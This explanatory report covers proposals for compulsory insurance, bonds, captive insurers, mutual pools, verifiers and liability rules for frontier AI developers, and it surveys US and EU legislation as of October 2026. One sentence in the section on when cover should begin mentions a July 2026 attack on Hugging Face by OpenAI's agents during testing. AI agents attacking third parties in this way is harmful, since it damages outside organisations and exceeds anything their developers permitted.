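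This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the run is dangerous will expect more people to share that belief than an expert who thinks it is safe would. She therefore sees "yes" as the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. The method doesn't require anyone to check whether a disaster happened, which makes it attractive for events that nobody can wait to observe.

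The survey works only if respondents expect most others to be honest. A developer that could halve a $100m fee by understating the danger would save $50m. Trout suggests either raising the survey payments enough to outweigh this gain, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second method is cheaper, but it gives each developer a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks. Surveying many more independent experts than developers would limit this effect.

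Developers could also agree to give low estimates for one another. Trout proposes heavy fines for this and rewards for whistleblowers. He would also ban participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, because people might then base their predictions on the poll rather than on what they privately know.

The independent experts may have conflicts of interest, since some will hope to work for a developer and others will depend on research grants that grow with the fees. Honest experts can also nearly all overlook the same danger, in which case the Bayesian Truth Serum will pay them for reporting their mistaken belief. Trout acknowledges that the method needs further testing.

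### Spending the money on safety research

Trout recommends using the revenue partly for research that helps developers reduce their risk and therefore their later fees. One company has too little reason to pay for such research alone, since its rivals can use the results. He would add public money to developers' contributions through a formula called quadratic financing:

*total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²*.

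If one developer gives $9m to a project, the government adds nothing. If nine developers give $1m each, the government adds $72m, for a total of $81m. Broad support therefore attracts much more public money than one rich backer does.

The formula gives developers a reason to disguise one contribution as several. A company that gave its $9m through nine apparently separate subsidiaries would attract the same $72m. Trout's proposal would need rules against such fraud, and against companies agreeing to support each other's projects only to attract the subsidy. Developers may also prefer research that lowers their fees to research that might reveal new dangers, so an independent body should control some of the money.

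### Paying people before an extinction

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of AI causing human extinction, makes a more radical argument about who should receive the money. He starts from the principle that nobody may risk other people's lives or property unless they can cover the possible loss.

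Ordinary liability insurance cannot enforce this principle for extinction, because an insurer would sell the cover for almost nothing, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore argues that the developer would have to pay everyone it endangers, in advance, to accept the risk.

American regulators often value a life at about $10m when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a developer charged for a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would owe $10 a person, or $80bn. For a 1% chance, it would owe $100,000 a person, or $800tn, several times what the world produces in a year. No developer could pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban.

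The amount the AI industry would have to pay depends heavily on how people value the loss. One reader of the essay took forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its output. Spread over 77 years, the whole industry's payments came to about $100bn a year. Valuing each life at $10m instead gives nearly $4tn a year, without counting people not yet born.

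Charging a fixed price for a risk also doesn't mean that the people exposed to it have consented. Some people would accept $10 for a tiny risk, while others would refuse any sum. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal could block a system. If officials set the price, they would have wide discretion over which activities to punish, and this troubled some of the libertarian readers the essay was meant for. The reader who arrived at $100bn a year also objected that developers might offer people a share of the vast wealth AI could create and then carry on as before.

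Soares agreed that the idea was underspecified and said he was not proposing a policy. He was arguing that even someone who believes in very little government should see imposing a risk one cannot pay for as a kind of theft. He doubts the world could organise such payments, and instead supports a global halt to AI development, enforced by states.

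## Designing an insurance or bond requirement for AI developers

No insurer can pay claims after a disaster that kills everyone, so a compulsory insurance law has to aim at smaller catastrophes. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, calls these the "insurable layer", meaning harm that private money can cover. The effects of such a law could vary widely depending on what the policies may exclude and who may sell them.

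### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two possible laws, one of which he thinks would achieve very little.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most capable models |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
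| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes |
| Who may provide cover | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captive that insures only its parent |

Insurers would probably sell the policies that the broad mandate requires. Several would compete for customers and data, keep prices fairly low and learn about the risk as claims came in. Many would also remove AI coverage from their ordinary policies and sell it separately, so businesses would at least know what their insurance covers. But most would exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

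An insurer has more reason to check a developer's precautions when the policy limit is high. If a $100m policy covered the $10bn developer with a 1% yearly chance of a $100bn accident, the insurer would expect to pay $1m a year, and the $300m precaution would save it only $500,000 a year. With a $2bn policy, the precaution would save the insurer $10m a year. That would pay for a team of engineers to check that the developer had taken it, and the insurer could refuse cover if it hadn't. The $2bn would meet only 2% of the victims' losses, so the policy's main value is that it gives an outsider a reason to examine the developer.

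Business policies usually exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so a narrow mandate has to override some of these exclusions. Trout would stop insurers from excluding infrastructure failures, harm from biological and similar weapons, and widespread failures of AI agents. His examples don't include war. If a foreign government's hackers stole a model and used it to attack a power grid, an insurer might refuse to pay on the ground that the attack was a war-like act.

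A policy can also pay much less than its limit suggests. Trout describes a company with a $5m limit per claim that suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays only $5m in total, because all the lawsuits come from one event. An AI law should therefore make the whole $2bn available for a single accident. It should also make insurers pay legal costs on top of that, since these made up about two-fifths of what insurers paid after Three Mile Island.

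### Which developers need cover?

The simplest way to decide which developers need insurance or a bond is by how much computing power they use. A bill in Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100m of computing, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Such thresholds are easy to check, but they can miss a small model that is dangerous or cover a large one that is fairly harmless.

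*The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) suggests making the required insurance cover rise with a system's hazardous abilities. A state agency would set the minimum, and a developer would have to find an insurer before deploying the system. Weil wanted to add this to SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill let developers avoid its main duties by certifying that they could reasonably rule out certain dangers, such as a system helping with a cyberattack that causes $500m of damage. Weil objected that a developer could be wrong in good faith and face no penalty. An insurance law with the same exemption would let the most overconfident developers avoid the outside check they especially need, so independent testers should decide who qualifies.

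Smaller companies could struggle to pay. At the earlier estimate of $202m a year, a $2bn policy would cost about twice the annualised revenue of Cohere, a Canadian developer, in mid-2025. It would cost Anthropic about 0.3% of its revenue, which had passed $65bn a year according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover if they do less business. This makes sense for harm that grows with use, such as accidents involving AI agents, but it works badly for weapons, because one customer with the right model may be able to cause a catastrophe.

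A legislature could instead exempt models that testers find harmless, whatever the size of the company. Some small developers would then have to stay out of the most dangerous work. Weil accepts this, arguing that unaffordable premiums steer companies away from activities that do more harm than good. That is true only if the premium mostly reflects danger, but in the $202m example, $200m of it is the cost of capital.

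### Which harms should trigger the policy?

Unlike a developer's customers, third parties have no contract in which to negotiate who pays when a model fails. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, therefore recommend leaving companies free to divide liability by contract except where third parties suffer the harm. A mandate can likewise require coverage only for harm to third parties, which keeps routine disputes between businesses out of the policy.

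The Future of Life Institute's model bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1bn of property damage. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months. An AI model whose medical advice killed two people a week would therefore meet the definition within a year.

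This protects victims of slow disasters but would be awkward to insure. Nobody would know whether a policy covered the first 99 deaths until the hundredth occurred. If 60 people died in November and 40 in February, two insurers might each argue that the other should pay. An insurance law could avoid this by making each insurer pay for the deaths that occurred during its policy period.

### When cover should begin and end

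Weil's 2024 proposal makes insurance a condition of deployment. That requirement would take effect too late for accidents during testing, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Requiring a new policy before each training run would fix this, but the insurer would have to set a premium for a system that did not yet exist.

In his later article, Weil proposes yearly policies that cover the developer instead of a particular model. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published its model weights or built a system with abilities beyond those already tested. He compares this with workers' compensation insurance, where an employer pays a premium based on its expected payroll and settles any difference from its actual payroll at the end of the year. Yearly policies seem the best of the three arrangements, because they cover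 training and internal use without a new policy for every update. The law would still have to specify whether a developer must stop work while the insurer reassesses it.

Cover also has to last long enough for victims of a slow disaster to claim. They need an "occurrence" policy, which pays for harm that happened while the policy was in force, even if the claim comes later. A "claims-made" policy pays only if the victim claims while it is in force.

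Developers that publish model weights need even longer cover. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that releases weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, and victims have six years to sue after discovering an injury. If a developer published a model in January 2027 and it caused a disaster in December 2031, victims could still sue in late 2037. If the developer had closed long before the disaster, a yearly policy would leave them with nothing.

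A legislature could make the developer buy all five years of cover before publication. At $202m a year, that would cost about $1bn, which few companies could recover from a model they gave away. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to models that testers found dangerous. The institute's bill exempts accredited universities, but a university's model could do as much damage as a company's.

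### Could developers move abroad?

The institute's bill applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm or if anyone can use the model there, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters. An insurance law could work the same way. A foreign company would need a certificate to sell its model in the state, just as a foreign tanker needs one to enter an American port.

Published weights are much harder to control, because even if a state forbade cloud companies from hosting an uninsured model, people could still download it from another country. The mandate would then burden domestic developers while leaving their foreign rivals free to publish. Collecting damages from a foreign company with no assets in the country would also be difficult, which is a good reason to require insurance before allowing it to sell there.

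### Should rich companies insure themselves?

If a law accepted a healthy balance sheet as proof of ability to pay, most leading developers would not need insurance. In mid-2025, Trout assessed which companies could pay a sudden $20bn judgment. He found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought many start-ups could not, though Anthropic might be able to, and he was uncertain about OpenAI.

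Anthropic has grown since Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2bn and its value at about $60bn. By the end of June 2026 it held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments, more than six times the $20bn judgment, although it had promised far more than that to cloud providers. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7bn in 2024, and by September 2026 its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70bn, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. OpenAI's ability to pay may still depend on its investors, because revenue is not cash in hand. Smaller developers would still struggle to pay such a judgment: in mid-2025 Cohere's revenue was about $100m a year and that of the French company Mistral was about $30m.

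Most of the companies that Trout's narrow mandate targets could therefore meet its $2bn requirement with their own money. If the law allowed this, the requirement would constrain few of them.

A reserve requirement would not change their behaviour much either. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act differently if his company had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash. The rule would keep the money available for victims but would not reduce overconfidence.

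Large companies often insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. A captive avoids an outside insurer's mark-up, gives direct access to reinsurers and lets the company keep more of its information confidential. But a captive that serves only its parent has little need to show anyone else that it is financially strong. If the parent's managers underestimate the chance of an accident tenfold, the captive will probably base its premium on the same estimate.

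### The cost of barring captives

Banning captive insurers would make a rich developer pay for capital it doesn't need. If a $2bn policy costs $202m a year and expected claims are only $2m of that, the other $200m pays outside investors to commit money that the developer already has. In return, the developer gets an outsider's judgement and pressure to take more care.

Whether that is worth $200m depends on how dangerous the system is. If it has a 1% yearly chance of a $100bn accident, expected harm is $1bn a year, so the insurer's involvement pays for itself if it cuts the danger by a fifth. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, expected harm is only $100m, and the policy costs too much even if the insurer eliminates the danger. The case improves greatly when an insurer can use the same capital to back unrelated risks. At the earlier figure of $20m a policy, a reduction of 2% is enough for the more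 dangerous system and 20% for the safer one. (These figures leave out what the extra precautions cost.)

The best argument for banning captive insurers may be the effect on smaller companies. Trout expects a shortage of insurers once the required cover goes much beyond $500m. If Google and Microsoft could use captives, smaller developers would have to find $2bn of cover on their own and might have to close. A ban would bring the richest companies into a shared insurer that smaller developers could also use.

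According to Trout, Weil would instead keep rich developers careful by preferring a policy that pays only after an accident has exhausted the company's own assets. Under this design, the $10bn developer would pay the full cost of a $5bn accident. An ordinary $2bn policy would reduce its share to $3bn and so weaken its incentive to take care.

But an insurer that pays only when a company has nothing left has little reason to inspect Alphabet, which could lose hundreds of billions of dollars before the insurer owed anything. Trout also thinks that fear of running out of money may make start-ups neglect safety, in which case a policy that pays earlier could help them.

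A legislature could compromise by letting a captive insurer keep half the risk if independent insurers took the other half and set the price for both. On a $2bn policy, this would cut the cost of outside capital from $200m to $100m. At a 1% chance of an accident, the $300m precaution would still save the outside insurers $5m a year, so they would have a reason to check it.

### A mutual, with a compulsory pool as the threat

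If no insurers were willing to provide cover, a $2bn mandate would stop frontier development, which Trout considers a "pyrrhic victory". He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and that it threaten to create a compulsory insurers' pool if they do not.

Suppose five developers each paid $200m a year into a mutual that might owe $2bn for one accident. After the first year, it would have only $1bn. The members could promise to pay the other $1bn after an accident, but the one that caused it might be bankrupt, so the other four would have to promise $250m each. If there were no claims, the mutual would have the full $2bn by the end of the second year. It could then return later surpluses to its members, which is why Trout expects it to be cheaper than other insurers. It would also need outside reinsurance to offset its members' shared optimism.

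In a compulsory pool, which American regulators call a joint underwriting association, insurance companies must provide cover together. Forty insurers could supply $2bn by taking $50m each. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1tn of spare capital in 2023, so they could afford it. The difficulty is setting a fair price. Insurers may charge drivers and homeowners more to recover their losses if the pool's price is too low, while useful AI systems may never reach the market if it is too high.

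Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and to do less to prevent accidents, though more than other insurers would. Developers would therefore have a reason to form the mutual before the government created the pool. He would require either body to have a strong credit rating and perhaps to search regularly for new dangers, because insurers have lost the most from risks they never considered.

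A single insurer would have great power over developers. If four established companies owned it as a mutual, they could keep out a new competitor by refusing to cover it or by requiring a precaution that only they could afford. An independent reviewer should hear appeals and be able to order cover at a price that reflects the risk. The reviewer must also be free to uphold a refusal, because refusing cover is the insurer's strongest means of enforcing safety.

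### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

Insurance pays only what a developer legally owes. In 2024 Trout proposed a special liability rule for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A legislature could define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the target. Developers would be strictly liable and would lose most defences based on their own care or the victim's conduct.

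Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could collect only from the developer. This would help insurers offer more cover, as it does for nuclear plants. But a hospital that carelessly switched off a model's safeguards would owe nothing to the people it harmed.

The Future of Life Institute's bill does not make businesses that use a model liable, but victims can still sue them for negligence under existing law. The bill also cancels contracts that would make customers reimburse the developer for its liability. Insurers might offer somewhat less cover under this rule than under Trout's, because they could face claims from both the developer and the business using the model. Still, this rule seems better for AI, since customers often decide what a model can access.

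Trout would also cap liability. He argues that developers would take about as much care with a cap of $200bn as with a much higher one, and that a higher cap would mainly discourage them from building systems at all. He wants to keep premiums affordable because AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay for it.

The cap does little for the insurer, though, because the policy limit already restricts what it can lose. It also wouldn't affect the $10bn developer, which could never pay $200bn. The cap mainly protects the richest companies. Suppose a company with $400bn in assets runs a system that earns $300m a year and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of doing $400bn of damage. Expected harm is $400m a year, so the company should shut the system down. With a $200bn cap, the company expects to pay only $200m a year, so it keeps the system running. A law could make premiums affordable by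 limiting how much insurance developers must buy, without also capping what they owe.

### Insurers or paid verifiers?

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet safety goals. A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 allows up to five of them in a pilot scheme. Their certificates will help developers in court but will not protect them completely.

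Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that judge them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling risky securities could shop for a favourable rating. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a bad assessment. Governments' lack of that expertise is a main reason for using private verifiers.

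Supporters of verification point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test electrical goods. Weil replies that the company earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, who backed its creation in 1894 and lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers can now pay for honest tests because their customers want products that will not hurt them. Customers of AI developers have much less reason to care about a danger that falls mostly on strangers.

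An insurer can hire the same specialists as a verifier, and it has more reason to want an accurate assessment of a developer's safety. If a safety fault raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 2%, an insurer that overlooks it on a $2bn policy loses an extra $20m a year on average. A verifier that makes the same mistake keeps its client and loses nothing unless an accident exposes the mistake.

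But if a fault would turn a $10bn accident into a $1tn one without making it more likely, the insurer owes $2bn either way, so it has little more reason than the verifier to find the fault. Weil concedes this and would keep government oversight for extreme risks. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A legislature could impose the same duties on verifiers, which would remove some of the insurer's advantage.

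His argument is strongest against verifiers that developers choose. A regulator could instead assign the verifier and pay it from a charge on the whole industry, so that it would not lose a client by writing a harsh report. That arrangement suits the most extreme risks, where the amount an insurer could lose is a poor measure of the harm. For smaller catastrophes, insurers could hire verifiers themselves, as Weil suggests.

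### Would insurance weaken public oversight?

Weil says the government could run his system without AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. But setting that minimum means deciding whether a model needs $500m or $5bn of cover, which requires some judgement of how dangerous it is, so the government would still need people who can test models.

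Trout accepts that relying on private insurers could discourage the government from developing that expertise, but he says insurers sometimes test safety rules that governments later adopt. For example, according to CSIS, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them. A law could keep AI regulators informed by requiring insurers to share their inspection reports.

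Insurers might also lobby to reduce developers' liability, since this would reduce the claims they pay. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence on the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because a single insurer covering every frontier developer would have more to gain from one change in the law than most insurers did then.

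### Where the law stands in October 2026

The European Parliament proposed compulsory AI insurance in October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for up to €2m for deaths and injuries and €1m for other losses, and would have had to carry insurance for those amounts. These limits were much better suited to an accident with a delivery robot than to a catastrophe. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, omitted both strict liability and compulsory insurance from its own 2022 proposal, which it withdrew in 2025.

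American bills have focused on who can sue and who inspects developers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would impose strict liability with no cap on damages if a state enacted it, but it would not require insurance, a bond or proof of funds, so a developer could still owe far more than it could pay. A companion text, the institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

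Members of Congress have also proposed making lawsuits easier. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that the AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that two senators announced a bill in October 2026 that would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if the developers ignored a known danger and lacked reasonable safeguards. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) describes another draft, published on 7 October, that would help victims sue.

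Other bills would reduce liability in exchange for safety measures. Under Illinois Senate Bill 3444, a developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people if it had published safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic backed a rival bill requiring independent audits. In Congress, the RISE Act would protect developers that disclose information about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 without co-sponsors, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no further action.

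A liability shield of this kind would undermine compulsory insurance. If the developer owes nothing for 100 deaths, its insurer owes nothing either and has no financial reason to prevent them. Weil adds that a shield encourages developers to take only the steps that earn it, whereas liability gives them a reason to look for any precaution that works.

The FRONTIER Act is a more promising place for an insurance requirement. Weil thinks an amendment could connect the Act's compulsory audits to insurance, but he may be too hopeful about its chances of passing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while those closer to the industry's existing practices had become law. A rule that barred captives would require the richest developers to buy coverage from outside insurers, which they can now do without.

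In September 2026, senators were also discussing direct safety duties. Under a plan described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The plan would put more of the burden of proof on developers than an insurance certificate does, but Reuters considered it unlikely to succeed, and President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules.

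Anthropic has proposed a narrower power to block models. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the power would apply only to imminent risks of at least $1bn in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers might pay the evaluators who assess those risks, which would recreate the conflict of interest that Weil describes.

The Senate plan could also affect state insurance laws. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that it would stop states from enforcing their own rules on some AI dangers, possibly including biological and nuclear weapons. Unless Congress made an exception, a state might be unable to require insurance against the catastrophes that a narrow mandate would cover.
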